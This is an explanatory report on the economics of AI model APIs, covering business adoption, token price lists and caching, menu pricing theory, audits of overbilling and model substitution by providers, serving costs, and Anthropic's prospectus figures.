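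Firms that had adopted AI still used it narrowly, with 57 percent using it in three functions or fewer. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy (45 percent) and information technology (41 percent). In 23 percent of all firms, workers used AI for their own tasks, mainly writing, analysing documents and searching for information, sometimes where the firm had not adopted it.

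A shop that drafts its advertisements in ChatGPT uses AI in marketing but has no API account. A dentist whose booking software calls a model may not know it, and the API customer is then the software company, which may serve thousands of dentists. The survey also leaves out developers abroad and people who build as a hobby. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that datasets on AI in business can support different conclusions because they measure different activities, such as inventing AI, using it, building it in-house or buying it from outside. For API sellers, the Census figure is best read as a rough indication of how many businesses their customers might still reach.

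### New firms and smaller teams

If a prototype costs very little, more firms should be able to start, and with fewer people. Investors say this is happening. In March 2025 Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator, said that AI had written 95 percent of the code at about a quarter of its current companies, and that some companies were reaching $10 million in revenue with fewer than ten staff. But Y Combinator selects and partly owns these companies, and a statement about the successful ones doesn't show how many small teams failed. Large funding rounds are also weak evidence because they reflect what investors expect, which Babina distinguishes from what firms have done.

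Measuring the effect would require counting the firms that open and close, and comparing those built on rented models with similar firms that are not. Demirer and colleagues count new model creators and inference providers, but not the application developers who buy from them.

The evidence on staffing at existing firms is better. In the Census data, staff cuts because of AI were rare, at 2 percent. But Bonney and colleagues also found that using AI in more business functions was associated with falling employment, though this does not establish that AI caused the fall. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports few layoffs but less hiring, based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Anthropic's customers are not a random sample of businesses, and the interviews leave out companies that tried Claude and gave up.

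Anthropic is an extreme case because it makes AI tools and has organised its work around them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior posts had become a smaller share of its technical hiring. The company produced more code per person and closed more sales per representative, and output rose as individual employees took up new AI tools. These results are an early sign of what heavy use can do, but they don't show whether a five-person company can now compete with one of fifty.

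### From training models to testing and supervising them

To sort a firm's emails, a developer can now write a page of instructions instead of training a model. The instructions would cover what counts as a complaint, what to do with a message that is both a complaint and an order, and when to pass an email to a person. Labelled emails are still useful for testing. The developer might run the instructions on 200 of them, compare the answers with the labels, and repeat this after every change to the wording or the model.

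Small tests can mislead. If one version of the instructions gets 190 emails right and another gets 194, the difference may be luck, and the developer needs more examples before preferring the second. Free-form answers such as summaries are harder to test because a good one can take many forms. The developer has to check particular facts, ask people to rate the results, or have another model rate them and check its ratings against people's.

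Developers also have to decide what to include in the prompt. For an agent, this means choosing which files, tool descriptions and past results to keep at each step. Leaving out too much deprives the model of facts it needs, but including too much adds to the bill and can make the model overlook the important part. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the average prompt on OpenRouter grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, while the average reply grew from 150 to 400.

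The arrangement of a prompt also affects its cost, because providers discount repeated text that they hold in a cache. According to OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026), cached text rose from close to 60 percent of agents' tokens in January to just under 90 percent in September. On average over the year, an uncached input token cost OpenRouter's customers nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token 28 times as much. If a cached token costs 1 unit, then 100 tokens made up of 60 cached, 39 uncached and 1 output cost 60 + 39 × 8 + 28 = 400 units. With 89 cached and 10 uncached, they cost 89 + 10 × 8 + 28 = 197 units, about half as much.

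As agents take on longer jobs, supervision takes up more of the working day. By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic employees used interactively logged six hours for every hour the employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools that show what their agents are doing, and managers increasingly look for judgment and independence when they hire.

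## How the bill for an API call is made up

The servers that answer an API call sort its tokens into categories, and the provider charges a different rate for each. OpenAI multiplies the tokens in each category by their rate and adds up the results. For the current models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the formula is:

cost = m × (U × input price + W × cache-write price + R × cache-read price + O × output price) + tool fees

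U is ordinary input, W is input that the servers process and store for reuse, R is input that they read back from that store, and O is output. The multiplier m is 1 for a standard request and changes with the speed the customer wants and sometimes the location of the servers. The table gives Anthropic's and OpenAI's list prices in autumn 2026, in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Input | Cache write | Cache read | Output |
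|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 12.50 | 1.00 | 50.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.20 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

### The items on the price list

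In every row, output costs five times as much as input, largely because servers generate a reply one token at a time but can process a prompt in bulk. Reasoning tokens count as output. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) reproduces a call in which a model used 2,624 reasoning tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, these would cost 13 cents, on top of the charge for the answer itself. Developers can influence the number of reasoning tokens through an effort setting, which has five levels for GPT-6 Astra. The price per token is the same at all five, so developers can't work out what an answer will cost from the price list alone.

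A cache write costs 25 percent more than ordinary input, and on Claude an unused entry lasts five minutes. A single read within that time more than recovers the extra cost. Anthropic also stores text for an hour at twice the input price, which pays off after two reads. To use the cache, a new prompt has to begin with exactly the stored text, so developers put standing instructions first and material that changes last.

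Customers who can wait pay less. OpenAI and Anthropic both halve their token prices for batches, which are sets of requests that the provider processes when it has capacity. OpenAI gives the same discount for "flex" requests, which may be slow. A firm could use a batch to sort a year's old emails overnight, but batches don't suit an agent that makes forty calls in a row, because each call depends on the previous reply. Anthropic charges double for fast mode, in which Claude produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly, and adds 10 percent for keeping the processing in the United States.

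These adjustments multiply. A million input tokens for Opus 5.5 cost 10 cents if the servers read them from the cache in a batch, and $17.60 if they write them to the one-hour cache in fast mode on American servers.

Very long prompts can also cost extra. When a prompt to GPT-6 Astra exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input and cache rates and raises the output rate by half for the whole request, not only the excess. Without caching, a prompt of 272,000 tokens with a reply of 1,000 costs $2.77. Adding 1,000 tokens to the prompt raises the cost to about $5.54. Most current Claude models have no such surcharge, but Haiku 5.5 charges five times as much once a prompt, including cached tokens, passes 100,000 tokens.

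Public price lists do not include discounts for committed spending. Anthropic's page mentions possible volume discounts and refers customers to the sales team. For Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic converts usage into one-cent units and applies negotiated discounts by billing fewer units. A start-up can therefore use the public lists to work out its own bill, but it cannot look up what its largest competitor pays.

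### An agent's bill

Suppose an agent on Claude Opus 5.5 makes 40 calls. The first prompt is 20,000 tokens long, and each later prompt is 3,000 tokens longer than the one before because it adds the model's previous reply of 1,000 tokens and 2,000 tokens of tool results. For N calls, a first prompt of c tokens and growth of g tokens per call, the total input is Nc + gN(N − 1)/2. Here that is 800,000 + 2,340,000 = 3,140,000 tokens, although the final prompt is only 137,000 tokens long. Without caching, the input costs $12.56 and the 40,000 tokens of output cost $0.80, for a total of $13.36.

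With caching, the developer pays the write price once for each token of the agent's history and the read price every time the agent resends that token.

| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache writes | 137,000 | $5.00 | $0.69 |
| Cache reads | 3,003,000 | $0.20 | $0.60 |
| Output | 40,000 | $20.00 | $0.80 |
| Total | | | $2.09 |

A cache read costs 5 percent of the input price for Opus 5.5, but still 10 percent for most Claude models. Many estimates assume the 10 percent rate, which would make this bill $2.69.

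Total input depends on the square of the number of calls, so long jobs quickly become expensive. An 80-call job would cost $45.92 without caching, 3.4 times as much as the 40-call job. With caching, it would cost $5.05, 2.4 times as much as the 40-call job with caching.

The saving from caching also depends on how soon each call follows the last. If a tool takes six minutes to return its result before the twentieth call, the cache expires and the servers have to store the whole history again, which adds 36 cents to the $2.09 bill. If a person approves every step and always takes longer than five minutes, the whole history is billed at the write price on every call, and the job costs $16.50, more than it would without caching. The one-hour cache would avoid this and bring the total to $2.50.

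Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol have the same input and output prices, but the cached job costs $1.04 on Sonnet and $1.34 on Sol because OpenAI charges twice as much for a cache read. Fable 5.2 has twice the list price of Opus 5.5 but the same cache-read price, and the job costs $3.57 on it, about 1.7 times the Opus bill. On Haiku 5.5 the job costs 17 cents, including 13 cents for the last 13 calls, after the prompt has passed 100,000 tokens. These comparisons assume that the job takes the same number of tokens on each model, which is rarely exactly true.

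### Why sellers offer a menu

A developer can choose among several models and either pay as it goes or commit to spending a certain amount. In *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) attribute such menus to sellers not knowing how much each buyer values the model. A million tokens may be worth thousands of dollars to a firm that drafts patents and very little to a hobbyist, and the seller cannot tell from the request how much the buyer would pay.

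Suppose a seller can offer three monthly budgets of tokens, which cost it $4, $16 and $64 to supply. Each budget holds four times as many tokens as the one before but is worth only twice as much, because extra tokens help less and less. The budgets are worth $20, $40 and $80 to a small firm, and $30, $60 and $120 to a larger one. A seller that could tell the firms apart would sell the small firm the middle budget for $40 and the larger firm the largest budget for $120, making a total profit of $80.

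If the seller can't tell the two firms apart, the larger one can buy the middle budget for $40 and gain $20. To prevent this, the seller has to cut the price of the largest budget to $100, and profit falls to $60. The seller does slightly better by withdrawing the middle budget and selling the small firm the smallest one for $20. The larger firm would then gain only $10 by trading down, so the seller can charge it $110, for a total profit of $62. The small firm ends up with fewer tokens than would be worth supplying to it, because the larger firm would be tempted to switch to a more generous cheap tier.

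The $110 contract works like a two-part tariff, which is a fixed fee plus a charge for use. The buyer pays $46 for access and $64 for tokens, which is what the tokens cost the seller. In 2025, Bergemann and colleagues' abstract described the best menu as a set of two-part tariffs with higher markups for more intensive users. The revision, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2026), describes the best menu as committed-spend contracts, in which the buyer pays for a budget and spends it on tokens priced at the seller's cost.

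Real buyers have many tasks and value each differently, which ought to make the seller's problem hopeless. In the model, one number sums up each buyer. If wᵢ is the value that a buyer puts on task i, and σ measures how fast extra tokens lose their usefulness, the number is:

θ = (∫ wᵢ^(1/(1−σ)) di)^(1−σ)

In the example above σ is one half, since four times the tokens give twice the value. A budget that delivers quality Q is worth θQ to the buyer, so the seller only has to sort buyers by θ. Bergemann and colleagues, in slides titled *The Economics of Large Language Models*, then find the best Q for each buyer from the condition

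θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ) = C′(Q)

where C′(Q) is the cost of a little more quality, F(θ) is the share of buyers with a lower number, and f(θ) is how common buyers with exactly that number are. The subtracted term is the price of the seller's ignorance. Improving the budget for one buyer forces the seller to charge less to everyone above. Nobody stands above the top buyer, so the term vanishes there and the top buyer gets the efficient amount.

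The result depends on the strong assumptions that there is one seller and that extra tokens lose their usefulness at the same rate for every task and buyer. For token budgets to be the best possible contract, a buyer's θ must also be unrelated to which tasks matter most to that buyer. If the heaviest spenders were mostly law firms, a seller could earn more by pricing legal work separately. OpenAI's higher prices for its security models may be a case of pricing by task, though the cost of vetting customers could also explain them.

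The slides also replace the single seller with a leader that competes against open models sold at cost. Buyers with a low θ then buy only the open model, and those with a high θ buy only the leader's, on much the same terms as before. Buyers in between also buy only the leader's model, but the leader has to give them enough quality that the open model isn't worth adding. This version assumes that the open model gains nothing from fine-tuning. Cursor's Composer 2.5, which the company trained from an open Chinese model, is a reason to doubt that.

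### Who decides how long a model reasons

With reasoning models, the provider partly decides how many tokens are used, whereas a menu of token budgets assumes that the buyer decides. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models a provider that sets both a token price and a default amount of reasoning, which the user can accept, change or refuse. In the model, the default affects the amount of reasoning only if users value the convenience of leaving it alone. Otherwise they get the amount they would have chosen themselves. Many developers probably leave such settings alone, in which case the default affects their bills.

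A provider that charges by the token earns more when the model generates more, while one that charges a fixed price per answer saves money when the model generates less. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) compares the two arrangements using 106 programming tasks and five model deployments. In the three deployments with price data, the per-token bill grew faster than the running cost each time the model made more attempts.

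The value of the extra work depends on how much a right answer is worth. Suppose more attempts raise the chance of a correct answer by five percentage points and cost 10 cents more to run. Ignoring delay and the harm from wrong answers, they are worthwhile only if a correct answer is worth more than $2, because 0.05 × $2 is 10 cents. If the provider would make the extra attempts under metering but not under a fixed price, metering is better only when a correct answer is worth more than $2.

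### Token counts the buyer cannot verify

Two customers can pay different amounts for the same text, because a model can produce it with different numbers of tokens. In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) had models translate, spell-check and rephrase short passages from Wikipedia, running each prompt 100 times. A Qwen model twice produced the same German sentence about a Brazilian river, once in 26 tokens and once in 28. At a fixed price per token, the second copy would cost 7.7 percent more.

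Even an honest provider can bill different token counts for the same text. The program that prepares training text always splits a given word the same way, but a model generating text picks one piece at a time and can build the word from different pieces. Where the counts for German output differed, the longest version cost up to 15 percent more than the shortest. The problem was more common in smaller languages. In Turkish and Swahili, at least 7 percent of prompts led one of OpenAI's GPT-5 models to produce identical texts with different token counts. Chatzi and colleagues propose that servers allow only the standard split, which made little difference to quality or speed in their tests. An extra 15 percent on all the output in the agent example would add only 12 cents.

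A dishonest provider could exploit the same ambiguity. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens and the provider bills for four, claiming a finer split. The customer sees the same word either way. The researchers prove that, among pricing rules that add up a price for each token, only charging in proportion to the number of characters removes the incentive to do this. Eight characters cost the same however the provider divides them. The provider's margin would then vary from token to token, since a long token costs about as much to generate as a short one.

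Charging by the character would not help with hidden reasoning, because the customer cannot see the characters to count them. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) uses "token inflation" to mean either reporting reasoning that never took place or prompting a model to reason longer than the question needs. Some auditing methods, such as the one in *Predictive Auditing*, try to estimate the true token count from the question and answer. In *CoIn* (2025), the provider instead commits to fingerprints of its reasoning tokens, and an outside auditor checks a sample without reading the reasoning. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, found that providers can pass such audits with inflated counts when they supply the evidence themselves. They recommend evidence that the provider does not control, such as proofs from secure hardware. Their work does not show that any particular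 company overbills.

Input token counts are easier to check when the model's token list is public. *AgentProv* (2026) examined 75 open-weight endpoints on OpenRouter, where an endpoint is one provider's offer of one model. It compared the input counts they reported with the counts expected from each model's official format. Nine endpoints reported extra tokens. Five of these reported only one extra, and none reported more than 25. The added cost is trivial, but a constant surplus suggests that the provider is adding text to the customer's prompt.

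### Which model answered

A provider might also answer with a cheaper model than the customer ordered. The substitute could be a smaller model from the same family or a quantized copy, which stores the weights with fewer bits and so needs less memory. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried the obvious ways of detecting this, and most failed. Programs trained to distinguish the text of original models from that of their quantized copies were right about 50 percent of the time, the same as guessing. Asking a model to identify itself revealed its family at best, and a hidden instruction could change the answer. On a broad knowledge test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent and its quantized copy scored almost the same, 77.8 percent.

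Cai and colleagues got a stronger signal from log probabilities, which measure how likely each token was under the model. But many providers do not release them, and the auditor needs a copy of the model for comparison. Their most robust option is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can prove which software and weights it is running. It reduced throughput from 971 to 943 tokens a second with 64 simultaneous requests. Customers would have to trust the chip maker instead of the provider, and providers would have to agree to use one.

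Tests based on text alone have since improved. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, scores each reply by how unlikely its words are under a local copy of the advertised model. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the test corrects for that shift and counts the replies that still stand out, which suggest a substitute. An audit takes 200 requests and costs less than 16 cents in API charges. When a substitute answered 10 percent of requests, the test detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it raised false alarms on at most 6.9 percent of audits of any honest provider. In ordinary use, it almost never detected an older Qwen model on its developer's own platform, even when that model answered 25 percent of requests. The test also needs the advertised model's weights, so it cannot check a closed model.

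There is evidence of unannounced changes to API endpoints, but it doesn't establish how common deliberate substitution is. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 17 "shadow APIs", resellers that offer closed models without disclosing how they obtain access. Some endpoints' answers matched a different model from the one advertised, but the direct tests covered only part of this market.

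Checking what an API provider delivers is becoming cheap enough to be routine. *Forty Questions* (2026) audited 96 OpenRouter endpoints for $7.20 in total, using questions that take one-word answers. Prices for the same open model differed by as much as thirtyfold between providers, which gives buyers a good reason to check. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) tests whether a provider delivers the reasoning effort the customer selected. In 12 audits of three models over several weeks, it certified every honest service. The difference between effort levels changed during those weeks, so an auditor relying on old reference answers could mistake an ordinary change for cheating.

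### Paying for quality instead of tokens

A buyer who pays for acceptable answers has less need to check token counts. In *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026) design a platform on which providers bid for a customer's recurring task. The customer sets a minimum quality, and the platform grades the answers as they arrive. It increasingly sends queries to the lowest bidder that meets the standard, but pays that provider roughly what the second-lowest qualified bidder asked. A provider's bid therefore affects whether it wins the work but not how much it is paid, so it has no reason to bid more than its expected cost. It would gain nothing by reporting extra tokens, and using a cheaper model would not harm the customer as long as the answers still met the standard.

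In an example from Rontogiannis and colleagues, two providers with equally good answers charge 6 and 7 cents a token, and their costs are 1 and 4 cents. Under posted prices the customer pays 6 cents. An auction for the task could bring that down to 4 cents, the second provider's cost. But if the second provider's cost were 8 cents, the auction would pay the winner 8 cents, more than the posted price. In experiments with Llama and Qwen models, users saved when providers' costs were close and sometimes paid more when one had a large cost advantage. A platform running such auctions needs at least two qualified providers, many similar queries and a reliable way to grade the answers, so the approach suits code that comes with automated tests much better than personalised sales emails.

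## What it costs to serve a token

Most of the cost of producing a token comes from renting or buying servers, and an idle server costs nearly as much per hour as a busy one. The cost per token therefore depends mainly on how many tokens each server produces in an hour.

### Reading in parallel and writing one token at a time

A server for large models contains several accelerators, which are chips such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) that do many calculations at once. The model's weights are stored in high-bandwidth memory, which is fast, scarce and mounted beside each chip. Whenever the model processes text, the chips must fetch those weights and calculate with them.

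When a prompt arrives, the chips process all its tokens together in a stage called prefill, and a prompt of 2,000 tokens may need only one pass through the model's weights. The model writes its reply one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it, so a reply of 2,000 tokens takes 2,000 passes. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) attributes the high cost of output to this difference. Each pass reads the entire model from memory, along with the growing record of the conversation, so memory speed limits how fast the model can reply.

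That record is called the KV cache. For every token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, known as keys and values, which the model uses to take account of that token when it processes later ones. The server stores them to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each new token. Prompt caching keeps this record after the reply ends, which is why a cached token costs so little to read again.

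The record a model keeps of a conversation takes up a lot of memory. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token. That is about 330 kilobytes per token, or 0.65 gigabytes for a 2,000-token conversation and 33 gigabytes for a 100,000-token one.

### Grouping many customers' requests

One read of the weights can serve many customers at once. Providers group requests into batches, and in each pass the server writes one token for every conversation in the batch. Suppose a server has 640 gigabytes of memory that delivers 28,000 gigabytes a second, roughly what eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. It runs the Llama model, whose weights take up 140 gigabytes. Memory speed alone would then set these ceilings:

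| Conversations in the batch | Data read per pass | Passes per second | Tokens per second, all customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2,000 tokens | 141 GB | 199 | 199 |
| 64 of 2,000 tokens | 182 GB | 154 | 9,850 |
| 15 of 100,000 tokens | 632 GB | 44 | 665 |

When a server handles 64 short conversations at once, each customer's reply arrives 23 percent more slowly than it would alone, but the server writes about 50 times as many tokens in the same time. Long conversations undo much of this gain. Fifteen of them nearly fill the memory, leaving no room for more customers, and the server has to read far more data in each pass. This is one reason to charge more for long prompts.

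Real servers fall short of these limits because they also spend time on arithmetic, moving data between chips and reading new prompts. To keep the batch full, the serving software replaces a finished request with a new one without waiting for the others to finish. A provider can also choose smaller batches, which give faster replies at a higher cost per token.

### From an hourly cost to a cost per token

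The cost of output follows from a short formula:

cost per million tokens = hourly server cost ÷ tokens served per hour × 1,000,000

Suppose a server costs $20 an hour and can write 5,000 tokens a second, or 18 million an hour. If customers keep it busy half the time, it writes 9 million tokens an hour at a cost of $2.22 per million. The cost falls to $1.23 per million at 90 percent use and rises to $11.11 at 10 percent.

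A steady load is cheaper to serve than an uneven one. If customers all work office hours in one time zone, the server might run at 90 percent of capacity for half the day and 10 percent for the other half, an average of 50 percent. Customers on other continents and batch jobs help to fill the quiet hours. A provider can sell overnight work at half price and still gain, because it has already paid for the server.

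Utilisation also makes price cuts hard to interpret from outside. PitchBook's analysts point out that a price cut comes out of the seller's margin unless better hardware or fuller servers offset it. A developer cannot tell whether a lower price reflects a cheaper way of serving the model or a subsidy that may end.

### DeepSeek's figures for one day

In early March 2025, DeepSeek published an overview of the system that ran its V3 and R1 models, including an unusually complete account of serving costs. Over 24 hours, it used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, they would have cost $87,072 for the day. Dividing the hourly rent of $16 per server by the speeds DeepSeek published gives the costs in the table.

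| | Tokens in the day | Average speed of one server | Cost per million | R1 price per million at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 608 billion | 73,700 a second | 6 cents | 14 cents cached, 55 cents uncached |
| Output | 168 billion | 14,800 a second | 30 cents | $2.19 |

Each customer received about 21 tokens a second, so a server generating 14,800 tokens a second was answering roughly 700 requests at once. The design of the models also helped, since V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token.

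On these figures, an output token cost five times as much as an input token, the same ratio as on many price lists. But 56 percent of the input came from the cache and needed very little computation. If the cached tokens cost nothing, uncached input cost about 14 cents per million tokens and output about twice that. The ratio on a price list is partly a commercial choice. PitchBook found that OpenAI charged six times as much for output as for input on its Sol and Luna models in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI charges five times as much on the GPT-6 versions.

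At R1's list prices, the day's tokens would have brought in $562,027. DeepSeek called this a 545 percent profit over cost, or a margin of 85 percent of revenue. The company said its actual revenue was much lower, because V3 was cheaper, its chat service was free and it gave discounts at night. The calculation also leaves out the costs of training and staff, and it depends on the assumed chip rent. At $3 per chip per hour, the margin would have been 77 percent.

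DeepSeek also used fewer servers at night, down from a peak of 278, and gave the spare ones to research. A company with no other use for those machines would have paid for all 278 around the clock, spending $106,752 a day, or 23 percent more than DeepSeek did.

### What Anthropic's accounts count

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, led to many articles about the company's margins, but several figures that look like the cost of serving customers measure different things.

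| First half of 2026 | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.28 billion | Metered usage (about 80 percent) and subscriptions |
| Cost of revenue | $2.4 billion | Supplying tokens to customers |
| Compute and infrastructure | $8.945 billion | All computing, including the training of new models |
| Research and development | $9.7 billion | Work on future models, probably including pay |

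The revenue, its split and the $2.4 billion come from Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, and the total for compute comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The $9.7 billion is probably Anthropic's whole research budget. Kahn describes it as computing and infrastructure for research, which cannot be right if all of the company's computing cost $8.945 billion. Subtracting the $9.7 billion and the cost of revenue from the company's $17 billion in operating expenses leaves a plausible figure of about $4.9 billion for sales and administration.

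Anthropic's revenue of $16.28 billion and serving cost of $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 give a gross margin of 85 percent, the figure in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Kahn reports that the serving cost rose 135 percent in a year, so it was about $1 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue was $1.16 billion in that period, which gives a margin of about 12 percent.

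Earlier estimates were lower. Before the filing, PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 expected to price AI* (2026) put Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44 percent. According to the economist DeLong's reconstruction of its reasoning, the research firm SemiAnalysis thought Anthropic's margin on inference had risen from about 38 percent to more than 70 percent within a year. If all compute counted as a cost of supplying the product, the margin for the first half would be 45 percent.

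Sales through cloud companies also make margins harder to compare. Anthropic records the full price on certain sales of Claude through cloud platforms and lists the platform's share as an expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). On some partner sales, OpenAI records only the part it keeps. Suppose a customer pays $100, the platform keeps $20 and serving costs $15. A company that records the full price and books the platform's share under sales expenses reports a margin of 85 percent. A company that records only the $80 it keeps reports 81 percent. If the first company instead counted the platform's share as a direct cost of the sale, its margin would be 65 percent.

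None of these figures is enough to determine the margin on a token. The $2.4 billion may leave out the computing behind free accounts, which companies can book as marketing, and it covers both subscriptions and the API. Calculating a cost per token would also require token counts by model and type. An average margin of 85 percent could include a much higher margin on uncached output and a loss on some heavy subscribers.

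A serving margin also leaves out the cost of training the new models needed to keep customers. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models that are six months old or less. If Anthropic stopped training new models, its margin would improve at first, but it would probably soon lose much of its revenue to competitors.

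### A profit in one quarter and a loss in the next

Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). In the second quarter of 2026 it spent 48 cents and made an operating profit of $974 million. These figures include the cost of training, so they understate what Anthropic earns from serving customers (Lorica, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO*).

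Some critics doubted that the improvement was real. In May 2026, *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, in the technology critic Ed Zitron's newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, argued that Anthropic's expected profit depended on a two-month discount on compute. At the full rate, Zitron wrote, costs would again rise in line with revenue. The longer record contradicts that prediction, since revenue grew fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 while spending on compute grew less than fourfold.

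Zitron was right, though, that the profit was sensitive to the price of compute. An amendment to the prospectus on 2 November added third-quarter results, which showed that revenue rose to $16.96 billion but Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

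Sacra puts total compute and infrastructure costs in the third quarter at $9.86 billion, so the short-term contracts made up about half of them. If short-term contracts cost 50% more than long-term ones, the same machines would have cost $3.3 billion under long-term contracts instead of $5 billion.

OpenAI's accounts are harder to use. In 2025 the company spent $34 billion and had revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). About $19 billion went on research and development and close to $6 billion on sales and marketing. That leaves about $9 billion for everything else, including the direct cost of serving customers, so the gross margin was at least about 30 percent and could have been much higher. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, calculate that about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, as did close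 to half of all its spending, or nearly $17 billion. That is more than the remaining $9 billion, so much of what OpenAI paid Microsoft must have been for research or marketing.

### Long commitments and customers who can leave

A provider that wants cheap compute has to commit to buying it years ahead, but its customers make few such commitments. According to Kahn, Anthropic warns investors that much of its revenue isn't backed by long-term commitments and that customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

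Estimates of Anthropic's spending commitments vary with the contracts they include. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven contracts worth $630 billion, 70 percent of which is non-cancellable. Kahn counts at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates roughly $800 billion. The November amendment lists a total of $895.4 billion, including short-term commitments, leases that have not started and deals signed after September. Sacra breaks that total down by when payments are due.

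| Period | Commitments due |
|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion |
| October 2027 to the end of 2030 | about $378 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $448 billion |

Against these commitments, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of September, plus $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The $146.6 billion would cover about two years of payments at the first year's rate, even if customers paid nothing. Meeting the commitments will be harder from October 2027 to the end of 2030, when they average about $116 billion a year. To earn $1.72 for each of those dollars, as it did on compute in the third quarter, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, about three times the third quarter's pace.

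That target is not absurd for a company whose revenue grew 47 percent in that quarter, but Anthropic expects growth to slow. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so decisions by a few of them could noticeably affect its revenue. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that customers had begun to complain about costs by June, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called such concern "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

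Such a mismatch can lose the provider money. Suppose it has committed to rent the $20-an-hour server for five years and sells tokens at $2 per million. At 90 percent use, it takes in $32.40 an hour. If half the customers leave, it takes in $16.20 and still pays $20. It breaks even at 56 percent use. Because the rent is fixed, cutting prices to win customers back makes sense as long as it raises total revenue.

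Anthropic has responded by offering lower token prices to companies that sign multi-year contracts with non-cancellable minimum spending. Bergemann and colleagues explain committed-spend contracts as a way to sort buyers who value tokens differently. Such contracts also help a seller with large fixed costs by shifting some of the risk of idle servers to the customer.

### Rate limits, paid priority and reserved capacity

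Providers can also have too little computing power. Anthropic has at times wanted more than cloud providers were willing to supply, and its contracts don't guarantee delivery on the schedule it prefers, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Serving also competes with other uses of the same machines. If the $2.4 billion and $8.945 billion figures are both right, serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026. The API's capacity therefore depends partly on how Anthropic chooses to divide its computing power.

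Developers mostly experience scarcity as a rate limit, a cap on the requests or tokens that a customer may send per minute. A program that exceeds its limit receives an error and must wait before trying again. Model companies usually raise the limits as a customer builds a record of paid bills. The limits keep one runaway program from filling the shared batches, and they let a seller ration capacity without changing its public prices. But a new firm whose product suddenly becomes popular may have to turn users away even if it is willing to pay full price.

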